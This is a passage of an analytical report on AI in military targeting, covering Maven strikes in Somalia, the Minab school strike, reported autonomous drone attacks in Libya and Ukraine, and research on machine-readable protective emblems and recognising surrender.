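Most of the increase in deaths comes from the rise in the number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

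The change in how often strikes harmed civilians is uncertain because the numbers are small: about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time. A few very deadly attacks can also strongly affect the average number of deaths per strike.

According to *Back Again* (2023), a study of the strikes, Airwars draws on American and Somali news, US military statements, other monitoring groups, replies to freedom-of-information requests and Somali posts on Twitter. Its totals change as evidence comes in. In February 2020, it put the minimum number of civilians killed since 2007 at 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The two periods in the 2023 study add up to 104, so Airwars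 must have added cases or changed its method of counting. The US military had admitted only two civilian deaths at the time of the earlier count, and has argued that al-Shabaab spreads false claims and forces local people to repeat them.

### Why the rise does not show that Maven caused it

Any of several other changes in Somalia at about the same time could have led to more strikes or more careless ones. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reports that this loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

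It is unclear how much the rules changed in practice. Thomas Waldhauser, the general in charge of US operations in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard on civilian harm, according to Informed Comment (2018). But he no longer had to ask the White House before each strike, which could have led to more strikes even if the standard for each stayed the same.

Strikes were also already increasing. The US military counted 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The article also quotes a statement on Amnesty International's findings that strikes had tripled since 2016. That implies roughly 15 or 16 strikes in 2016, so they more than doubled in the year before Maven could have had much effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase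 to Maven, even though it began earlier.

Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets faster, which would naturally lead to more strikes. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reports, citing Manson's book, that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, but does not say that these figures apply to Somalia. The developers had trained those models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so it was probably their most familiar terrain. Maven may even have prevented some deaths, but fewer than the other changes caused.

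A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same places and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi therefore concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data supports that conclusion, although the article's headline suggests a stronger one.

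A case from Syria shows more clearly how the software can contribute to a death. In 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a man named Barakat and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Barakat's friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not released the results of a second review.

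If this account is right, people mistook the passengers for a threat after the software had correctly detected their vehicle. Without the detection, the men might well have driven past unnoticed. Better detection protects civilians only if the people using it have enough time and information to identify what it has found.

Palantir did not directly address the Somali figures in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes. A spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company as it prepares for a divided Washington. The spokesperson's claim might be true, but supporting it would require the same unpublished strike records.

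### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. Its protection depended on whether the targeting records were up to date, rather than on anyone recognising a gesture or an emblem.

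A US military analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the Minab school strike, but investigators found that colleagues missed the analyst's note because computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to check the old intelligence again, and that the military ignored them for "expediency".

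Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Senior officials cited in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were citing overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. These accounts can be reconciled, because even if AI did not produce the outdated record, it could have made the record more dangerous by speeding up the process and leaving less time to notice that the record was old.

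Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Software could have helped, since it is suited to comparing old and new satellite images to find a new wall. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the wall and a separate entrance were visible in the images, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

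No-strike lists can go out of date in the same way, and aid groups are especially exposed because they often move their clinics, warehouses and staff houses. A missing entry may mean that someone checked the building and found no reason to protect it, or that nobody has checked it since an aid group moved in. A program that treats a missing entry as permission to proceed in both cases will repeat the omission every time it runs. Recording the date of the last check, and blocking approval when that date is too old, would at least force someone to look again.

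### What is known about strikes on marked aid workers

No public record yet shows that an AI-generated list or an AI detection led to a strike on marked aid workers, including the World Central Kitchen team. The Lavender officers said that target lists included civil defence workers, but they did not name any the army killed as a result. Anyone the army bombed at home at night would probably not have been in uniform or in a marked vehicle.

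This is weak evidence that no such strike has happened, because the militaries hold nearly all the relevant records. The Pentagon has not released its Minab review or said which strikes in Somalia used Maven. Israel has not published the names that Lavender flagged, so nobody outside the army can compare them with the names of the paramedics and rescue workers who died in Gaza.

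## Drones that choose their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

An Israeli officer with twenty seconds to check a name on Lavender's list could still reject it, but nobody can reject the target an autonomous weapon chooses once a crew has launched it without a radio link. Published reports describe three possible attacks of this kind: by Turkish-made drones in Libya in 2020, by Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut in 2024, and by a Russian drone in the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026.

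### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive near Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey had supplied the government with drones and jamming equipment. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) reported on the war to the UN Security Council. Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the passage that made the report famous.

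The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives onto its target and explodes. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

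The passage does not establish that robots hunted people without human control, although several news outlets concluded that this might have happened for the first time. Because of the word "or", ordinary piloted drones could have carried out any or all of the attacks. The remark about connectivity describes the weapons' programming, not their use on a particular day. An operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself, as the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021) reported.

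The Panel also did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The Panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but this seems to mean losses among Pantsir S-1s, a Russian-made air defence system, and their crews, because the preceding sentence is about the Pantsir. An article from The Verge in the same case study interprets the phrase as losses among Haftar's forces in general. The government's forces were also firing heavy guns and rockets, so it would have been hard to attribute a death to one type of drone.

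Specialists who read the report disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones chose targets themselves. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work in this way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021), but STM's marketing described onboard machine learning that responds to targets such as "vehicle, person etc." Both statements could be true if the software finds the targets and an operator must approve every attack.

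Even if the drones did act alone, attacking retreating soldiers was not in itself illegal, because retreat is not surrender. Soldiers can run to save their lives without giving up, and a retreating unit usually keeps its weapons and may fight again. But the Panel wrote that Haftar's units usually retreated "in disarray". Soldiers in disarray are more likely than most to throw away their weapons, and convoys leaving a battle often carry the wounded. It is therefore especially important that a weapon sent after them can recognise surrender and medical transport.

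### What an object detector can report

The target list in STM's marketing, "vehicle, person etc.", resembles the output of an object detector, a program that draws labelled boxes around things in a picture. STM has not published the details of its software, but most detectors work in broadly the same way.

Developers first choose a fixed list of classes, such as person and vehicle. They collect thousands of pictures, and people draw a box around each object and label it with a class from the list. During training, the program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its own boxes and labels match the human ones. When it later receives a new picture, it proposes many boxes and calculates a raw score for every class in each box. One common design then converts the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 100%:

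confidence in a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose the classes are person, vehicle and background, and a soldier with his hands up produces raw scores of 4, 0 and 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the confidence in "person" is 54.6 ÷ 56.6, or about 96%. The other two classes get about 2% each. The program discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold the developer sets, perhaps 60%, and passes the rest to whatever steers the weapon.

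The formula has no place for a class that is not on the list. The detector must divide its 100% between person, vehicle and background, whatever the soldier is doing. Its inner layers may well respond to raised arms, because arms help to distinguish people from tree stumps, but the last layer reports only the class. The law divides the same scenes differently:

| In front of the camera | Detector's output | Legal position |
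|---|---|---|
| Soldier firing a rifle | Person | Lawful target |
| Soldier with his hands up | Person | Hors de combat if he is surrendering |
| Badly wounded soldier lying still | Person, perhaps with a lower score | Hors de combat |
| Paramedic with a stretcher | Person | Protected |
| Ammunition truck | Vehicle | Lawful target |
| Ambulance on medical duty | Vehicle | Protected |

A stricter threshold would not solve this, because the score measures how closely part of the picture resembles the training pictures labelled "person", not whether the person is a lawful target. Raising the threshold from 60% to 95% would spare people who are half hidden or far away, including some who are aiming a rifle. It would not spare the soldier in the example, who stands in the open with his arms up and scores 96%. A man lying wounded in long grass might escape, but only if the detector happened to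 miss him.

Some targets of older autonomous weapons could avoid attack. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto anything that transmits like an air defence radar. A radar crew can switch off the transmitter, leaving the Harpy nothing to detect. A soldier facing a weapon that attacks whatever its detector labels "person" has no comparable option except hiding. Developers can add classes for raised hands or emblems, and some have tried, but a detector without those classes will not learn them in flight.

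### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the first detailed claim by someone involved that autonomous drones killed soldiers. He described a test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published his account on 10 June 2026, about two years after the test, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

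Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". They then searched a set area and attacked whatever targets their software found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

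Most reports place the test near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, just to the west, and adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* observes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence. He sells drones and may want customers to believe that his industry's products are deadly. But he described something that Ukraine's own rules now forbid, at an event hosted by its embassy, which makes pure invention less likely. It is also an inference that the autonomous drones caused the deaths, because the drones that flew over afterwards found bodies in an area where other weapons had presumably been firing too.

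He said the drones kill everything in an area, but by his account ten of them hit only two soldiers and a truck. There may have been little else there, or some drones may have crashed, missed or attacked the same target as another drone. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarising a report by Ars Technica, notes that nobody knows how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with human pilots. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the test as a sign that people are still militarily useful for choosing and hitting targets.

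If the drones did attack everything their software found, the only decision that could protect anyone was the choice of area before launch. A commander can exclude most civilians by picking a strip of front line with no villages left in it, but not people who are hors de combat, because the front line is where soldiers surrender, lie wounded and wait for medics. It is also where Ukraine's I Want to Live project tells Russian soldiers to stand with their hands raised and wait for a drone. A soldier who followed those instructions inside the chosen area would have been attacked like anyone else unless the planners had checked with the project first, and no published account mentions such a check.

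The two dead soldiers had probably not surrendered, since most soldiers at the front are not surrendering at any given moment. But the drones, as Kokhanovskyy described them, would have attacked the soldiers even if they had.

### Ukraine's rules on human decisions

Ukraine says that people decide whom to attack. The defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an attack, according to UNITED24 Media. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, and that the army takes great care to avoid civilian casualties. Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) also said that people make the decision to attack.

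It is unclear whether the 2024 test broke the ministry's rules, because no published account gives the date they were introduced. The rules may also not be firm. UNITED24 Media writes in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Either the ban allows exceptions for tests, or the government interprets "autonomous" more narrowly than most people would.

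The rule probably requires a person to choose or confirm the target, even if software then steers the drone. Small Wars Journal describes it as a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, but that cannot be literally right, because both armies widely use software that follows a target after the operator has chosen it.

Its value depends on when the person looks. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that the software can put a square around a target a kilometre away before the pilot has even noticed it. Suppose the drone's camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 30 degrees. At 1 km, each pixel then covers about 41 cm:

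1,000 m × (30° ÷ 1,280) × (π ÷ 180°) ≈ 0.41 m

A truck 7 m long would span about 17 pixels, which may be enough for a detector to label it a vehicle. A red cross 1 m wide on the truck's side would span between two and three pixels. A standing man would be four pixels tall, and his arm would be a quarter of a pixel thick. A pilot who approves the attack at that distance is relying on the label, because the picture has no detail that could show surrender and hardly any that could show an emblem. The arm would not be a full pixel thick until the drone was about 245 m away, less than nine seconds before impact at 100 km/h.

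The ministry is right to ask for a check in the final stages, when the pilot can see the most. But a low-flying drone is also most likely to lose its link then, which leaves the pilot with only the earlier, poorer view.

Ukrainian pilots have called off attacks on soldiers who threw away their weapons, which they could not have done with a drone that had no link to its operator. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because the operator is under constant pressure to defer to the machine. The 20 seconds that officers spent on each of Lavender's targets support his point about pressure, but the Ukrainian pilots' decisions show that his conclusion goes too far.

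### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

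Ukrainian investigators think that operators programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station and that its software was then meant to find a propane tank and steer into it. They examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. Each piece of evidence supports a different part of their account:

| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
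| No antennas for contact with an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drones | A drone flying to fixed coordinates would be silent too |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots | The drones could analyse pictures on board | They might have used the pictures only to navigate |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones could stay on course by comparing the ground with the pictures | Following a route does not involve choosing a target |
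| Code listing categories of target, including propane tanks | The software could choose a target itself | The code may have come from a different drone |

The code is the most important evidence, because everything else in the table would also fit a drone that only navigates by camera. The investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad (Tu.no), reports that the data came from drones that had not exploded, so it did not come from the one that killed three people. Meduza also notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The case that this drone was autonomous therefore relies partly on its similarity to the others in its group. This inference is reasonable, since an army would probably not mix two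 control systems in six identical drones, but Ukrainian officials supplied nearly all the evidence for it.

The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching a tank, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. Nobody has explained why, but its design may be the reason. A single camera shows a tank's direction, but does not directly show how far away it is or whether the corner of a building is in the way. A small aeroplane also cannot stop or turn on the spot. At 90 km/h and banked at 45 degrees, its turning radius would be about 64 m, so it would have difficulty avoiding a wall that its software detected late.

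If the investigators are right about the target, the drone's calculations did not include the people at the petrol station, and a direct hit on a propane tank might have killed more of them. The deaths did not result from a detector mistaking people for tanks. The operators who chose a petrol station in a city had to establish that it was a lawful target and consider who would be there. The published accounts mention no military use of the station.

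Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to show that anyone intended the deaths. But according to the investigators, the operators also selected the place, so this understates their choice. His argument would be stronger for a drone that searched a whole district for propane tanks. Such a drone might find one behind a clinic or an aid group's kitchen, and a detector trained only to recognise tanks would label it like any other.

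The hardware is not a serious obstacle to building more of these drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the computer costs a few hundred dollars and is available through resellers, although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

### No record of the last seconds

In most of the cases where people decided to fire, investigators had evidence to examine. Cameras filmed the World Central Kitchen cars, the hostages' white flag and the men on the wrecked boat in the Caribbean. The owners of these recordings have released little of the footage, but a court or a new government could still demand it. The test near Bakhmut apparently left no recordings, because the drones transmitted no video and anything they had stored on board was probably destroyed when they exploded.

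The drones that flew over afterwards could show that two men were dead, but not what they had been doing when the attack drones arrived. A man killed with his arms raised would not still have them raised, and a rifle lying 20 m away might mean that a soldier had thrown it down to surrender, or that the blast or another soldier had moved it. Missing logs and video make violations "harder to verify and easier to deny", according to Small Wars Journal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly argues that when jamming has cut off a drone's communications, nobody can check what it targeted, even afterwards.

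The same problem arises in Libya. Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 that chooses its own target "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A survivor could describe the explosion, and perhaps say that he had raised his hands, but he could not say whether a person had been watching.

It would therefore be a mistake to take comfort from the lack of any known case in which an autonomous drone killed someone who was surrendering. Suppose an army carries out 100 autonomous attacks on soldiers, and in five of them the victim has his hands up. If each of those killings has a 2% chance of becoming known, perhaps because an enemy drone happens to film it, the chance that none does is:

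0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The army would have a 90% chance of having no known violations even after five killings of men with raised hands. If a second drone filmed the attacks and reviewers could identify three-quarters of such killings from the video, the chance of finding none would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The absence of known violations would only then be good evidence that the weapon, or the people choosing where to send it, had spared those who surrendered.

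The unexploded drones in Zaporizhzhia show that such weapons can leave readable data, but only when they fail. This data may help investigators learn what the designers wanted to hit, though the drones that killed people are the least likely to have left any. A separate camera drone avoids this bias because it survives the attack. To deliver its footage, it needs either a working link or a safe flight home, and armies turn to autonomous drones mainly where jamming makes links unreliable. Even with a working link, the camera drone's crew may see a man raise his hands and be unable to stop the attack, because the drones diving towards him have no receiver.

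## Attempts to make machines recognise emblems and surrender

Researchers in Australia and Germany have proposed ways for weapons to recognise raised hands, white flags and protective emblems, and the ICRC is developing an emblem that computers can read. Their publications contain detailed designs and a few example pictures but no error rates for recognising surrender, so outsiders cannot tell how well such a detector would work in a war.

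### A weapon that can refuse a target

*AI in Weapons*, by the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, compares two ways of building legal rules into a weapon. A "maximally just" weapon, as they call it, would determine for itself which attacks the law permits, which would include judging whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed a prototype program of this kind, called an ethical governor. Scholz and Galliott consider the problem very hard and warn that such complex reasoning could itself introduce fatal errors.

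They prefer a "minimally just" weapon, which leaves the choice of target to people. Its software has a short list of things that rule out an attack: protected symbols, protected places, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are hors de combat for other reasons. If the weapon's sensors unexpectedly detect one of these in the target area, the software overrides the order and aborts the attack.

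Scholz and Galliott argue that software which can only stop attacks will never actively harm a protected person. This is true if nothing else changes. But a missile that turns away from its target still lands somewhere and could harm people there, and commanders might check targets less carefully if they expected the weapon to catch their mistakes.

The software reacts only to unexpected signs because an enemy could otherwise protect a barracks by painting a red cross on it. If planners have already seen the cross and judged it to be fake, the weapon ignores it. The design could therefore save people whom the planners overlooked, but not people whom they saw and misjudged. The officers who ordered the second strike on the boat in the Caribbean had watched the two survivors for more than half an hour. Nothing about the men was unexpected, so a minimally just missile would not have aborted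 the strike.

Scholz and Galliott want developers to share their code and training images openly, so that poorer countries can use them and researchers can look for weaknesses. They also suggest making such software a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

### The detector and the field hospital

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of an image that might contain an object, then classifies each region. In their example frames, it drew boxes around tents and trucks, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. When a cross lies inside a tent's box, a simple rule can label the tent as carrying a red cross.

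Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, tried the same approach to recognising surrender. The published examples show a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air near a rifle that neither is holding. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also track a sequence in which someone holds a gun, drops it and raises both hands. This sequence would be better evidence of surrender than a single frame, because people also raise their arms to climb a wall or shield their faces.

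The examples prove only that the detector sometimes recognises clear emblems and simple gestures. The article does not say how many pictures the researchers tried, how far away the camera was, or how often the detector missed a sign or reported one that was not there. The hospital frames show colours, which a thermal camera would not record.

The case for such a detector rests on how often people make mistakes. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, mostly involving forces that had lawyers review their strikes. In the vast majority, the attackers had failed to notice civilians or mistaken them for fighters. In 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the charity had reported the hospital's location and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

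In the arrangement they propose, either the operator or the machine can stop an attack. If each misses 20% of protected people, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person in only 4% of cases:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But their mistakes will often be related. If the emblem does not show up in a thermal image, the operator and the detector will both miss it, and the second check adds nothing. The two checks also add to the number of lawful targets that escape. If each wrongly protects 5% of them, together they protect almost 10%:

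1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975

Devitt and colleagues would therefore combine the detector with other information. They recommend Whiteflag, an open standard for sending all sides in a conflict messages such as "this is a hospital" or "this convoy has changed its route". It records the messages on a blockchain, a shared database whose records are very difficult to alter. Senders can encrypt a message so that only trusted recipients can read it. Developers showed that the protocol works technically, but it had reached only level 5 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity.

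Whiteflag might have helped the World Central Kitchen team more than any detector, because the brigade never received the details of their convoy. A permanent record would also make it harder for an army to deny that it received a warning. But the brigade's staff would still have had to look at the messages. USAID, the American aid agency, was leading work on a similar system that could feed information directly into military networks. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, and it is unclear what happened to the system.

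### Emblems outside visible light

The ICRC recognised in the 1970s that a visual emblem alone could no longer provide effective protection, according to its law and policy blog. The treaty annex's rules on flashing lights, radar transponders and black primer date from the effort to supplement the emblem.

Many red pigments let near-infrared light through, so a red cross painted directly onto a white surface may look almost as white as its background to an instrument that detects this light. Black primer under the red paint absorbs the light and makes the cross appear dark. This helps with night-vision goggles but not with thermal cameras.

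A thermal emblem needs a material that emits heat poorly, such as metallic tape. The tape reflects the cold sky instead, and therefore looks cold itself. The total radiation leaving a surface that faces the sky is:

radiation = *εσT*⁴ + (1 − *ε*)*σT*ₛ⁴

Here *T* and *ε* are the surface's temperature and emissivity, and *T*ₛ is the temperature at which the sky appears to radiate. If a car roof is at 17 °C under a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −23 °C, ordinary paint with an emissivity of 0.95 would appear at about 15 °C, and tape with an emissivity of 0.3 at about −9 °C. That 24 °C difference would be obvious on most thermal displays. Under thick cloud that radiates as if it were at 7 °C, the difference shrinks to about 6 °C, which is still easy to see. The emblem would have to be on the roof, because tape on a car door would partly reflect the warm ground. It would also have to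 be clean, since dust emits heat well, and large enough for the camera to resolve its shape.

Researchers at the German armed forces' university and staff college in Hamburg have proposed a much more ambitious design, an emblem that weapons could detect by radio and radar as well as by camera (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*). They expanded the design the following year with funding from the German defence ministry (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024, *A next-generation protective emblem*).

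Their best argument for it concerns armoured ambulances. Many armies use the same vehicle to carry troops and casualties, and mark the medical version only with small painted emblems. The German artillery shell SMArt 155 searches for targets with infrared and radar sensors. It checks a target's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. An armoured ambulance could match all three, and the shell has no sensor that can detect the colour of a cross.

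For a hospital or another fixed site, Hinck and colleagues propose the following exchange:

1. The hospital continuously transmits a radar signal that contains its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses GPS to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is authentic.
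4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital, similar to the tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods.
5. If the tag replies correctly, the weapon stops its attack and steers away.

They estimate that the radar signal could give up to 30 seconds' warning before a missile arrives. A cruise missile flying at 250 m a second covers 7.5 km in that time, which leaves plenty of room to turn. The tag is a weaker part of the design because its range may be anything from a few metres to a few kilometres. If the missile accelerates sideways at five times the force of gravity (49 m/s²), the distance it can move off course in time *t* is roughly:

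sideways distance = ½ × 49 × *t*²

If the tag replies when the missile is 1 km away, the missile has four seconds left and can move about 390 m sideways. At 100 m, it has 0.4 seconds and can move about 4 m, so it would still hit the hospital. The missile should therefore start turning away before the tag replies, and the reply should confirm that decision.

Mobile units are harder to protect because they have no fixed position to enter in the database, and a paramedic cannot carry a radar transmitter. Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the system by putting tags on all weapons. A drone would then treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. This would spare people by default, including civilians who have never heard of the scheme. But every manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to fit tags to all the rifles already in use. A fighter could also remove the tag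 so that the drone treated him as protected. The law allows medics to carry light weapons, so their tags would make them look like fighters. A drone might also treat a soldier who has just dropped his rifle as armed because the tag is still close to him.

The same researchers propose building field hospitals in the shape of a large cross. Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, and could recognise the shape without a camera. The researchers do not report building or testing any of these systems.

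### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The ICRC has made most progress on an emblem for computer networks. In 2022, it revealed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Its digital emblem would show anyone probing a hospital's or aid group's computers that those computers are legally protected. The ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) stresses that the emblem is not a security tool and, like a painted cross, cannot block an attack.

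The digital emblem will use cryptographic certificates, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. These are small, digitally signed files that other computers can check, and web browsers already use them to confirm that a website is genuine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the project. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* notes that the Red Cross and Red Crescent's international conference passed a resolution by consensus encouraging further work. A second phase, intended to bring the emblem into practical use, began on 9 July 2026 with partners including Switzerland, Microsoft and the Saudi government (Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026)). The newsletter that introduced Seydtaghia's report *ICRC launches a digital emblem* cautioned that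 armed forces and other hackers might not respect the emblem.

The digital emblem marks a hospital's servers but not its ambulances, so it would not stop a drone from attacking them. It could still make a physical emblem of the German kind easier to build, because both need a trusted body to issue certificates and cancel them after misuse. Hinck and colleagues prefer the ICRC for this role and think a blockchain would add complexity without removing the political disputes about who deserves protection. A practical obstacle is that a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while an electronic tag without its own power supply holds about one kilobyte.

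### Recognising people by their condition

Someone who has just been wounded has no transmitter and may not be able to gesture. Hinck and colleagues use the term "passive protective emblem" for everything in a picture that would let a machine recognise such people, including their posture, injuries and what those around them are doing.

Their main tool is pose estimation, in which software locates a person's joints in a picture to work out the position of the body. Developers would train it on examples of people fighting, lying in wait, surrendering and lying wounded. They would collect these from online drone videos, films and computer games, with equal numbers from day and night and from ordinary and thermal cameras. The 2024 article prints eight stills from drone videos taken just before an attack. Five show wounded soldiers or people helping them, and three show soldiers hiding or waiting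 in ambush. The stills also show why the task is difficult, since a man lying motionless in a ditch may be wounded, dead or waiting to shoot.

The closest recent test comes from a British project to help medics. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a small commercial drone to film healthy teenage cadets acting out six behaviours. Four represented injuries: a hurt arm, a hurt head, limping, and walking before collapsing. Running and crawling represented uninjured soldiers. Chest sensors recorded the cadets' heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. The researchers altered some of these readings to resemble those of injured people, using records from intensive-care patients.

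The software identified the behaviour correctly in 71.4% of cases from video alone and in 85.7% with sensor readings added. Nearly all the scores in the article are multiples of one seventh, so the test probably used only seven clips. If so, adding the sensor readings raised the number of correct answers from five to six. Six out of seven is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a battlefield.

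The test's categories also differ from the legal ones. Someone with a hurt arm or a limp may still be fighting, and a badly wounded soldier may crawl, which the test counted as uninjured. Enemy soldiers would not wear the drone operator's chest sensors, so the video-only result is the relevant one for a weapon. Ahmad and colleagues designed the system to help medics decide whom to treat first and say it is not yet ready for the battlefield. They plan to add thermal cameras and collect more data.

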